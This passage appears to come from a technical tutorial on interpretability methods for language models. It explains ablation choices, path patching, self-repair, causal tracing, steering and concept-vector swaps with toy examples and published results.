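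| Replacement | Change in the logit of "8" | What the change measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −6 | Everything the head writes, including what it writes on every text |
| Mean over many texts | −1 | How the spider prompt differs from the average text |
| Value from the anthill prompt (resampling) | −2 | How the spider prompt differs from the anthill prompt |

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Setting an activation to zero can also remove a constant that later layers rely on, so Belrose and colleagues replaced the component along each erased direction with its mean. Resampling with a matched prompt is the same as damaging a clean run. If the replacement comes from an unrelated prompt, the result depends on which prompt the researcher draws. McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacements for each prompt and found that the effects of individual replacements varied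 a great deal, but on average they reduced the removed layer's direct effect to about zero.

The mean also depends on which texts are averaged. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They averaged each head's output over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information that one name occurs twice. The original sentences all repeat a name, so an average over them would have kept that information, and the ablation would have left part of the mechanism in place.

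To remove one direction and leave the rest of an activation a alone, the researcher subtracts the component along that direction. For a direction d of length 1,

a′ = a − (a · d) · d.

In the toy state (2, 0, 0, 0), removing the "spider" direction lowers the logit of "8" from 4 to 0. Removing the direction of the J-lens vector for "8", (1.5, 0, 1, 0), leaves (0.62, 0, −0.92, 0), and the logit falls to −0.92. That vector overlaps with "spider", so projecting it out removes most of "spider". It also subtracts "8" from a state that contained none, which leaves a negative amount.

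The kind of ablation also affects normalisation. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens that the head had supported most. The final normalisation divided by a smaller number on 91 per cent of these tokens with resampling, 99 per cent with the mean and 100 per cent with zeros, which enlarged whatever remained in the residual stream. Zeroing the output of another head in that layer sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even though the head had been supporting it.

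### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects everything that later layers compute from the changed activation. Suppose that in one network, head B reads head A's output and adds 4 to the logit of "8". In another, A adds 2 to that logit directly, and B reads A's output and adds 2 more. Removing A lowers the logit by 4 in both networks.

Path patching distinguishes the two by changing A's output along only one route. Wang and colleagues introduced it in these steps:

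1. Run the original prompt and the comparison prompt and save both sets of activations.
2. Choose a sender and a receiver, such as head A and the logits.
3. Work out what the receiver would get if the sender had its value from the comparison prompt and every other attention head kept its original value.
4. Give the receiver this input, compute everything after it as usual, and measure the output.

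For the direct route from A to the logits, the change is 0 in the network where A acts only through B, and −2 in the network where A also writes to the logit itself. In Wang and colleagues' version, MLPs on the route can still respond to the change, so the result isn't exactly the direct effect, which is measured with the MLPs held fixed too.

The receiver can be just one input of an attention head. Changing only the head's query shows whether the sender influences which positions the head attends to, and changing only its values shows whether the sender influences what the head copies.

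### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

On sentences like the one about Mary and John, GPT-2 Small gives the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average, and the right name has the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues traced this difference backwards from the output, using path patching at each step.

Wang and colleagues began with the paths from single heads to the logits at the last position. Three heads, in layers 9 and 10, pushed the output strongly towards the right name. On average, 59 per cent of their attention went to "Mary". These heads generally copied whatever name they attended to, so the team called them name movers. Two other heads lowered the logit of the name they attended to.

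The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. These heads attend from the last position to the second "John", and patching them made the name movers attend more to the first "John". Patching into the values of these four heads then identified earlier heads at the second "John". Some of these earlier heads attend to the first "John", while others attend to the word after it and use information that still earlier heads have placed there.

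These early heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John". When Wang and colleagues altered the position information, the logit difference fell at least 88 per cent as much as when they patched the four heads themselves. Changing the name while keeping the positions had less than 8 per cent of the effect of patching the heads. A lens that decodes activations into words would have revealed little about this step, because a position in the text is not a vocabulary item.

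The full circuit has 26 heads, including backups that normally play little part. When Wang and colleagues replaced every other head with its mean, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the logit difference. But a smaller circuit, without the backups and the two opposing heads, came within 0.1 of the whole model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. A circuit that leaves out both helpful and harmful parts can score well because the omissions cancel out, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe as an unsolved problem for judging circuits.

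Wang and colleagues therefore added a test for completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compared how the two performed. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the removal should affect both similarly. When they removed heads at random, the smaller circuit did badly and the full circuit passed. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations of heads to remove, they found some for which the full circuit and the model differed by 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore still missing some of what the model can use for this task.

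The explanation yielded a correct prediction. If the model avoids "John" because that name occurs twice, adding a sentence that repeats "Mary" should make it err more often. With such a sentence added, GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Adding a sentence that repeated "John" instead had no such effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. They also left the MLPs unexplained. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them destroyed the model's ability to do the task.

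### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads began to copy the right name. Researchers use the term self-repair when later parts of a network compensate for a missing one.

Suppose a unit adds 4 to the logit of "8", and a backup unit adds 3 whenever the first adds less than 1. Removing the first unit lowers the logit by only 1, because the backup turns on and restores 3 of the 4. Removing the backup alone changes nothing, because it was inactive. Removing both lowers the logit by 4. Testing the units one at a time therefore underestimates both, while a gradient estimate for the first unit would give the full 4.

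Erasure, as in gelu-4l, can produce the same measurement. If the first unit adds 4 to the logit and a later unit responds by subtracting 3, removing the first unit also ends the subtraction, so the logit again falls by 1. To tell the cases apart, the researcher has to compare what the later parts write before and after the removal.

McGrath and colleagues made that comparison on Chinchilla and found both mechanisms. In one example, after they removed the attention output of layer 18, the attention output of layer 20 contributed more to the top token. Late MLPs, which tend to lower the top token's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes together made up for about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

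This Chinchilla model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups come from dropout. McGrath and colleagues suggest that components may sometimes fail during training even without dropout, which would favor robustness, though they call this conjecture.

Rushing and Nanda extended the measurements to single attention heads and ordinary training text, using a million tokens for most models. They define

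self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a token's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on average. But the amount varied enormously between tokens for the same head, and it sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. A researcher tracing one token therefore can't correct a measured effect by adding back a typical amount of self-repair.

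Some of the repair involves no backup at all. Let S be the divisor in the final normalisation before the removal and S′ the divisor after it. If nothing else responds,

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 · 15 − 1.02 · 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they had to cap extreme values to get this figure and treat it as a rough indication. They recommend that researchers avoid zero ablation and either hold the divisor fixed or use path patching.

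A few neurons often account for much of the remaining repair. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron in the last MLP made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. The neurons responsible change with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16 per cent of tokens. A researcher therefore can't list a head's backup neurons once and remove them along with the head on every prompt.

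*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) finds that layers also counteract each other when nothing has been ablated. It compares the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer partly reversed the previous layer's contribution through roughly the first two-thirds of the network. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' vectors was about −0.2, while independent vectors with the same number of dimensions would almost never have a cosine below −0.1.

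Patrawala and colleagues then changed how much of a layer's output the next layer received. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it made the next layer write in the same direction as the missing output, partly replacing it. This compensation was strongest in early layers, and they caution that it may have a different cause from the correction in ordinary runs. They measured directions in the residual stream, so the results do not show how much of any particular logit is restored.

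GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern. Much of what researchers know about patching comes from GPT-2, but its circuits may be a poor guide to how newer models respond when a layer is missing. A "spider" direction in one layer's output may also be gone a layer later, so it is worth patching the residual stream at several successive layers.

Self-repair makes a small effect hard to interpret, since the component may be unimportant or other components may be substituting for it. Large effects remain informative. Heimersheim and Nanda note that if backups make up for 70 per cent of an important head's contribution, the remaining 30 per cent usually still stands out, because most heads contribute almost nothing.

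### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

The best-known use of patching is to find where a model stores facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of the subject in prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They then restored clean activations to see which ones brought back the right answer, a procedure they called causal tracing. The effects of the MLPs were concentrated in the early-middle layers at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues concluded that the model retrieves the fact there, and developed a method that changes a fact by editing the weights of an MLP in that region.

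When Zhang and Nanda repeated the test on GPT-2 XL, much of this concentration depended on the method. With noise, restoring MLP outputs produced a clear peak around layer 16. When they replaced the landmark with another one instead, the peak was a half to a fifth as high and no longer stood out. Meng and colleagues had also restored several neighbouring layers at once. With noise, as in the original setting, restoring windows of three, five or ten layers gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the summed effects of restoring the same layers singly. Single layers gave only a weak peak, so the tall one reflects the combined effect of restoring several layers together.

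Noise may also break the mechanism the researcher wants to observe. In the sentences about Mary and John, replacing a name left GPT-2's name movers working normally, except that they attended to the other name. Adding noise made them divide their attention almost evenly between the two names. Restoring the four heads that steer the name movers recovered all of the logit difference after a name replacement, but only about half after noise. Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, replacing tokens gave a sharper peak than adding noise.

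Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the layers where causal tracing located a fact were not reliably the layers where editing it worked best.

The toy network suggests how this can happen. We could make it answer "6" on the spider prompt by changing an earlier layer to write "ant", or by changing the last layer to add to "6" whenever it reads "spider". Both edits work because each changes the information somewhere on its way to the output. Tracing is meant to find which activations carry the original fact, but an edit can override that fact elsewhere. So a successful edit does not show that the model stored the fact in the edited layer, nor does a failed edit show that tracing was wrong about the activations.

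### Choosing corruptions, and current practice

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words with similar ones, and using noise only when no suitable replacement exists or the tokens can't be aligned. They advise corrupting different words in turn. They suggest patching single layers first and trying windows of layers only if single layers have little effect. Their experiments covered only the restoring direction and models with up to 6 billion parameters.

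Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish between exploring and confirming. To find candidates, they patch one component at a time, using prompts that differ in a single respect so that it is clear what a positive result refers to. To confirm a proposed circuit, they vary everything the circuit should respond to, damage all the components outside it at once, and check that the behaviour remains. When a circuit includes components that work against the answer, it is useful to measure KL divergence as well as the logit difference, because KL divergence penalises deviations in either direction.

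According to *PatchLens*, studies now normally sweep across layers, positions and many prompt pairs. *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2025) uses patching first to locate activations involved in recalling a fact, then to check whether they play their hypothesized roles. The indirect-object task also remains in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study GPT-2 Small's errors, partly because earlier work had already mapped the circuit.

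Patching takes computing time, and Tufanov and colleagues note that someone also has to write the contrasting prompts by hand. They built their tool on an attribution method that avoids this work and is about 100 times faster than patching.

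## Swapping one concept's vector for another's

Activation patching copies every difference between two runs. If a patch at "webs" changes the answer from 8 to 6, the copied vector may contain "ant", but it also contains whatever else distinguishes building anthills from spinning webs. A lens provides a vector for each concept, so a researcher can change how strongly an activation contains "spider" and leave the rest of the activation alone.

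### Steering

The simplest such edit, steering, adds a multiple of a concept vector v to an activation h:

h′ = h + α · v.

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. In the toy network, adding twice the "ant" vector (0, 1, 0, 0) to the spider state gives (2, 2, 0, 0). The last layer then adds 4 to both "8" and "6", so the two answers tie. Steering towards "ant" doesn't remove "spider", so both concepts still affect the output.

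The researcher must also choose α, and almost any output will change if the push is strong enough. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, measured how strong a push is needed in three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. At the last token of each question, they picked the word that the Jacobian lens ranked first most often across the last ten layers. They then steered towards or away from that word, increasing the push in steps of 1 per cent of the activation's length until the answer changed. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer at an average push of 12.7 per cent if the original answer was correct and 4.3 per cent if it was wrong. Correct answers withstood stronger pushes in all three models and on all five datasets, but the size of the push separated correct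 from wrong answers only moderately well, with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.75. A push of fixed size may therefore change one answer and not another simply because some answers are more resistant to steering.

Gurnee and colleagues used steering to check a trace. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked it what it detected. When they started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, the most likely next word was "elephant". The Jacobian lens had ranked "elephant" near the top at a comma in the user's message, which suggested that the model took its answer from there. They then added the vector for another word, such as "lightning", to the activations of that message. The model named the added word in most trials, and "lightning" did not appear in the reply before the model reported the thought.

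### How a coordinate swap works

A coordinate swap removes one concept and inserts another, and the activation itself determines the amount. For a source concept s and a target concept t, the steps are as follows:

1. Put the two concept vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix, V = [v_s v_t].
2. Compute the coordinates c = V†h, where V† is the pseudoinverse of V. These are the two amounts of v_s and v_t whose sum comes closest to h.
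3. Exchange the two entries of c to get σ(c).
4. Replace the activation with h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), and run the rest of the model.

The swap doesn't change any part of h at right angles to both vectors. In the toy network, swapping "spider" and "ant" at (2, 0, 0, 0) exchanges the coordinates 2 and 0, giving (0, 2, 0, 0). The last layer then adds 4 to the score for "6" and nothing to the score for "8", so the answer changes from 8 to 6.

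The pseudoinverse matters when the two vectors aren't orthogonal. Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (2, 0), which is pure "spider". Its dot products with the two vectors are 2 and 1.2, as if it also contained "ant". The pseudoinverse gives the correct coordinates, 2 and 0, and exchanging them produces (1.2, 1.6), which is pure "ant". An edit based on the dot products would leave 1.2 of "spider" and add only 0.8 of "ant".

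An edit in one place may not last, because later layers can recompute the original concept from unedited activations. Gurnee and colleagues therefore apply their swaps at many token positions, usually all of them, and over a band of layers. Exchanging the coordinates a second time would undo the first exchange, so a swap over several layers has to hold the coordinates at their new values.

If the model uses "spider" to answer 8, ablating it should make 8 less likely, but many kinds of damage would do the same. In the toy network, ablation leaves (0, 0, 0, 0), and all four logits are zero. A swap should change the answer to 6, which crude damage is unlikely to produce. Getting the predicted answer is stronger evidence if that answer was improbable before the swap. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it, they chose replacements that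 were not among its ten most likely answers.

### Hidden steps and plans

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers first tried the swap on individual prompts in Sonnet 4.5.

| Prompt | Swap | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider → ant | 8 → 6 |
| Second line of a couplet after "The soldier marched into the night," | fight → light | "coming fight" → "morning light" |
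| In Chinese, the opposite of 小 (small) | big, bigger → long, longer | 大 (big) → 长 (long) |
| Think of a sport, then name it | soccer → rugby | soccer → rugby |

In the couplet, the lens showed the planned rhyme, "fight", before the model had written any of the second line. Swapping the vector for "fight" changed an earlier word in that line from "coming" to "morning". So a trace of "coming" would have to include the vector for "fight", which the model had not yet written. In the Chinese example, swapping only the vectors for English words changed the model's Chinese answer to match.

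Another prompt listed past choices between A and B, ending with A, and described the model as either happy or sad about the latest outcome. The task was to consider whether to repeat or switch the choice and to answer with one letter. Although the prompt mentioned both strategies, the readouts at its end contained words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the vectors for these two groups of words changed the answer from A to B after a happy outcome and from B to A after a sad one.

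To find out how often swaps work, Gurnee and colleagues wrote 50 two-step factual questions. For each one, they replaced the hidden step with another concept chosen at random from the same category, and counted a success only if the matching answer became the top token. Swaps succeeded on 54 per cent of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are high for such a specific prediction. A swap can fail even if the model used the hidden step, because the lens's vector may be a poor match for the model's own representation of it.

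### One vector for several questions

If later layers use the same representation of France to retrieve different facts about the country, one swap should change the answers to different questions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the vector for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The same edit changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. This is stronger evidence than one changed answer, because a vector that only made "Beijing" more likely would not also produce "Asia".

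The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four items and four questions in each category. Testing each question with all 12 ordered pairs of items gave 192 trials. The predicted answer became the top token in 76 of them. Doubling the size of the edit raised this to 101. *J-Space* reasonably presents these figures as evidence that different questions can use the same concept vector, but not that the vector fully controls the answer.

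At normal strength, the swap succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of the 48 with number words. The other 34 successes came from months and animals, mostly months. When a swap failed, the top token was usually still the original answer, and the predicted answer often appeared further down the list.

The failures were concentrated where the source concept was only weakly present before the swap. Gurnee and colleagues measured its presence by the cosine similarity between the unmodified activations and the concept's vector. Rewriting the formula shows why this matters:

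V(σ(c) − c) = (c_s − c_t) · (v_t − v_s).

If the source and target coordinates are both small, the swap barely changes the activation.

A swap can then fail even if the answer depends on the concept. Suppose a variant of the toy network stores most of its information about the spider in a fifth number, which the lens's vector misses. The last layer adds max(0, 3·(spider + fifth number) − 2) to "8". If the spider entry is 0.5 and the fifth number is 1.5, a swap moves only the 0.5 to the ant entry. The last layer then adds 2.5 to "8" and nothing to "6", so the answer is still 8. Doubling the swap's strength lowers the spider entry to −0.5 and raises the ant entry to 1, so the last layer adds 1 to both "8" and "6".

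The result for number words has the same ambiguity. The model may compute with small integers in a form that the lens does not show, or the vectors for the number tokens may not match the directions the model uses.

### Could the concept vector contain the answer?

Replacing the vector for "spider" with the vector for "ant" could change the model's answer from "8" to "6" even if the model never used the concept of a spider to work out the number of legs. The "spider" vector might contain some "8", and the "ant" vector some "6", in which case the swap would insert part of the new answer directly.

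Overlap between two concepts' vectors does not show which vector contains the other concept. In the toy network, the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "8" are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0, 1, 0), with a cosine of 0.83. They overlap because the vector for "8" contains "spider", although the vector for "spider" contains no "8".

Swapping the J-lens vectors for "8" and "6" therefore also changes the spider and ant entries. The state (2, 0, 0, 0) has coordinates 0.92 and 0 along these vectors, and exchanging the coordinates changes the state to about (0.62, 1.38, −0.92, 0.92). The last layer then adds 2.15 to "6" because of the new ant entry. The final logits are about −0.9 for "8" and 3.1 for "6", so the answer changes, but mostly because the swap inserted "ant". A successful swap of answer vectors therefore does not prove that the model had already computed the answer at that layer.

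We can tell concept swaps from answer swaps by the layers at which they affect the output. After the toy network's last layer, the state is (2, 0, 4, 0), and swapping the entries for "spider" and "ant" no longer affects the "8", though swapping the entries for "8" and "6" still does. If the model first identifies the animal and then looks up the number of legs, concept swaps should take effect at earlier layers than answer swaps.

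Gurnee and colleagues tested this by applying both swaps over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5, using trials in which the swap had succeeded. The concept swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth. If the concept swap worked only by inserting the answer, both should have taken effect at the same depth. The test is fairly conservative, because answer vectors that contain some of the concept, as in the toy network, would make answer swaps work earlier and narrow the gap. However, the concept swap could still have inserted the answer on particular questions, since the result is a median. The result may also depend on the model or the questions, as Neel Nanda's group found that answer swaps worked better throughout in Qwen 3.6 27B.

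Gurnee and colleagues ran a more direct test using arithmetic. On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Sonnet 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. They swapped the vectors for different parts of this calculation across the upper half of the network.

| Swap | Answer it implies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | Implied answer becomes the top prediction |
| 21 → 63 | 63 · 2 + 7 = 133 | Implied answer becomes the top prediction |
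| doubled → tripled | 21 · 3 + 7 = 70 | Implied answer becomes the top prediction |
| 7 → another number | Depends on the number | Implied answer becomes much more likely, but 49 stays first |
| 4 or 17 → another number | Depends on the number | Almost no effect |

The first two swaps both insert 63 but lead to different answers, so an answer hidden in the vector for 63 could not explain both results. The later layers must have used 63 in place of the number it replaced and then done the remaining steps. The last row suggests that the model does the first addition in a form these vectors do not capture, even though it clearly uses both numbers.

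For the same prompt in Opus 4.5, the group also replaced intermediate results without using the lens. They averaged activations over many prompts in which an intermediate result had one value, did the same for another value, and added the difference between the two averages at a single layer. Replacing 21 changed the answer at about 71 per cent of the model's depth, replacing 42 did so at about 79 per cent, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers. The Jacobian lens first ranked each number highly at these same depths, so on this prompt the order in the readout matched the order in which the model used the numbers.

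### Is the J-space part of a concept special?

A concept's representation might also include directions outside the J-space, the part of activation space that a few J-lens vectors can reconstruct. Swapping along those directions could work as well as swapping within the J-space. To compare the two, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each hidden step without using the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all concepts. They split each probe into its J-space part, a sum of up to 25 J-lens vectors, and the remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance.

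| What the researchers swapped, on 90 two-step questions | Predicted answer came first |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two concepts | 60% |
| J-space part of the probes | 61% |
| Remainder of the probes | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The remainder had some effect, but most of that effect disappeared when the concept could not re-enter the J-space. This suggests that later layers convert information from the remainder into J-space form before using it to answer the question.

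The group found a sharper difference when the model had to name an item it was thinking of. With all edits scaled to the same size, swapping J-lens vectors brought the new item into the top five answers on 88 per cent of trials. Swapping the J-space part of independently built concept vectors did so on 59 per cent, and swapping the remainder did so on 5 per cent. The rate for the remainder fell to zero when the group held the relevant J-space coordinates fixed.

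Part of this advantage arises because the lens's vectors are the directions that, on average, raise the chance of saying a word. This explains the item-naming result better than the two-step result, because the answer to a two-step question is a different word from the concept. Holding the coordinates fixed also blocks every change along those directions, including changes unrelated to the swapped concept, so the 6 per cent may underestimate what the remainder can do through other routes.

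### Readable concepts that the output does not depend on

In the experiment with passages in an unnamed language, the language's name was readable in all four tasks. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answers to questions about the language on essentially every trial, but largely did not affect how the model continued the passage or whether it detected an inserted French sentence. The answers that changed were the language, the author, the word for "hello" (from "Hola" to "Bonjour") and the currency before the euro (from the peseta to the franc).

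Gurnee and colleagues made this swap only at the tokens of the question. The passage kept its original activations, so the model could have used them to continue in Spanish. But those activations were also available when the model was asked to name the language, and its answer still followed the swap. This supports the explanation that the model represents the language in at least two forms and uses only one of them to answer questions about it.

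This selectivity did not replicate in the smaller models tested in *JLence*. In Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and in Gemma-2-9b, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the models named, but it also made them continue the passage in French. The repository attributes the difference to model size, suggesting that smaller models use these directions more widely. The reproduction was informal and done by one person, so differences in how the swap was applied could also contribute.

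In a second experiment, the relevant concept was missing from the readout. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of roughly equal length. To continue such a passage with line breaks in the right places, the model has to track how many characters fit on a line. The researchers compared this task with two questions about the same text, using a swap that replaced the vector for each number in the forties with the vector for the corresponding number in the sixties.

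| Task | Numbers in the readouts | Output before → after the swap, in one passage |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text with matching line breaks | None | Line break in the same place |
| Give the number of characters per line | At 20 positions | 46 → 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | F → S |

The third task is the most informative because the model never writes a number. It has to hold the count internally and work out the first letter of "forty-six". After the swap, it gave the first letter of a number in the sixties. Results were similar across 11 passages.

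The failed swap in the first task is weak evidence by itself. If number vectors are barely present in an activation, exchanging their coordinates changes almost nothing, so the line break would have stayed in place whatever the model used to choose it. But the model placed its line breaks correctly, so it must have represented the line length in some other form. In the Spanish passages, the source concept ranked high in the readout, so the swap did change the activations, and the unchanged continuation is better evidence that this output did not depend on the swapped vectors.

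A concept's role can also depend on the layer. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that implied a concept, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked the model to name either the country described or a different one. Ablating the vector for "France" between 38 and 54 per cent of the model's depth left its ability to name France largely intact, but it wrongly output "France" about five times as often when the task was to name a different country. Ablating the vector between 75 and 92 per cent of the depth made "France" less likely in both tasks. These results are averages over 63 sentences. They suggest that "France" was readable in the earlier layers whether or not the answer depended on it, and that the model used it there mainly to avoid giving "France" as the answer when asked for a different country.

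Other measurements support the idea that a word in the readout can be separate from the representation the model uses to process text. When the researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python, "python" became much stronger in the readout, but a probe for the actual programming language, with its J-space part removed, hardly changed. Across four kinds of text property, including programming language and verb tense, text that had the property moved the matching probe by three to six standard deviations, while an instruction to imagine the property moved it by no more than about one. Swapping the "python" vector for another language's in such a case would test the imagined property, not the one the model uses to read the code.

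### Earlier work, longer concepts and open models

Researchers had redirected hidden steps before the Jacobian lens existed. Gurnee and colleagues describe a study similar to their own, in which Li and colleagues used the logit lens to find the intermediate entity of a multi-step question in the middle layers, then changed the answer by patching along the decoded directions. There is related evidence from whole activations in a small transformer trained by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, where an entity's vector could often be replaced with a vector for the same entity from a different fact.

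Swaps also work for concepts whose names are longer than one token, if the researcher has a vector for the whole name. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, the model answered "Russian". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced a template vector for "Tchaikovsky" with one for "Beethoven", the answer changed to "German". The same swap failed with J-lens vectors for the first fragment of each name. Across 112 pairs of concepts, swaps with J-lens vectors succeeded much less often when the names were longer, while template vectors worked about equally well at every length.

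Gong and colleagues likewise report that swaps with their own phrase vectors moved open models' answers towards those associated with the replacement. They first checked that such a vector represents the whole phrase. They split 500 single-token words into two pieces, such as "air" and "port", and built a vector from each pair. In 98 to 99.8 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the closest of the 500 words' J-lens vectors was the original word's. With the first piece alone, the match rate was at most 58.2 per cent.

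The *JLence* repository reproduced the swap of "France" for "China" in three open models. As a control, it applied the same edit to a prompt about Germany, whose answer should not change.

| Model | Continent, in the prompt about France | Capital, in the prompt about Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Europe 0.70 → Asia 0.70 | Berlin falls from 0.48 to 0.008 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Europe 0.88 → Asia 0.90 | Beijing stays at about 0.005 |
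| Gemma-2-9b | Europe → Asia 0.96 | Berlin 0.58 → Beijing 0.72 |

In all three models, the edit also changed the capital, language and currency given for France, but only the 7-billion-parameter model passed the control. In Gemma, the edit affected Germany as strongly as France, so it replaced something closer to "European country" than to "France". The pseudoinverse cannot prevent this because it corrects for the overlap between the vectors for France and China, but not between those for France and Germany.

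The equivalent control for the spider prompt is to apply the same swap to "The number of legs on the animal that barks is". An activation that contains neither "spider" nor "ant" has both coordinates at zero, so swapping them should leave the answer at 4. If the answer changes to 6, the edit inserts "ant" regardless of the animal, and the original change from 8 to 6 is much weaker evidence that the model used "spider".

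## When an intervention changes the output for the wrong reason

An edit can produce the answer a researcher predicted, but through a mechanism the network never uses on ordinary text. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when a researcher patches an activation along a single direction.

Suppose one part of a network holds only two numbers. The first, the unread number, is 1 on the spider prompt and −1 on the anthill prompt, but no later layer uses it. The second, the dormant number, is 0 on every prompt, but if it were 1, a later layer would raise the logit of "8" enough to make that the answer. The state of this part is therefore (1, 0) on the spider prompt and (−1, 0) on the anthill prompt. The network computes its answers elsewhere.

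Patching along a direction v of length 1 replaces only the component along v:

patched activation = a_anthill + (a_spider · v − a_anthill · v) · v.

Along the diagonal, v is about (0.71, 0.71), and the two components are 0.71 and −0.71. Multiplying their difference, 1.41, by v gives (1, 1), so the patch turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The dormant number is now 1, and the answer changes from 6 to 8.

No other simple patch does this. Patching the unread number, alone or together with the dormant one, gives (1, 0), which has no effect because only the first number changes and nothing reads it. Patching the dormant number alone replaces 0 with 0. The diagonal works because it takes the difference between the prompts from the unread number and writes part of it into the dormant one. A researcher who tried only the diagonal would conclude that the model uses this part of the network to identify which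 animal the prompt describes.

### Searching for a direction that acts as a variable

An automatic search can find this diagonal, though nobody would choose it by hand. Many such searches rely on causal abstraction, a framework developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, which compares a network with a simple program that the researcher proposes. For the spider prompt, the program might identify the animal, store it in a variable, and look up the property the prompt asks about.

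To test the program, the researcher takes the variable's value from a source prompt and inserts it into the program's run on a target prompt. Suppose the source prompt is a question about the class of animal that builds anthills ("insect"), and the target prompt is a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the target run makes the program output 6. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the network and the program give the same output.

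Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the part of an activation that matches the variable. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, describe it in roughly these steps:

1. Multiply the activation by an invertible matrix W to express it in new coordinates, and assign a few of these to each variable in the program. The remaining coordinates hold everything else.
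2. Replace one variable's coordinates in the target run with those from the source run, convert back with the inverse of W, and run the rest of the model.
3. Adjust W by gradient descent until the network's answers match the program's. The model's own weights stay frozen.
4. Measure interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of prompts.

When W is a rotation and the variable has a single coordinate, step 2 is the same as patching along one direction. The training objective rewards any W that produces the right outputs, whether or not the network normally uses those coordinates, so the search may combine an unread direction with a dormant one.

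### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences in which John gives something to Mary. The model tracks which name comes first, and they trained DAS to find one direction that encodes this order. They searched in two places at the last token, the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and the residual stream after that layer. Wang and colleagues had found that the MLP contributes little to this task.

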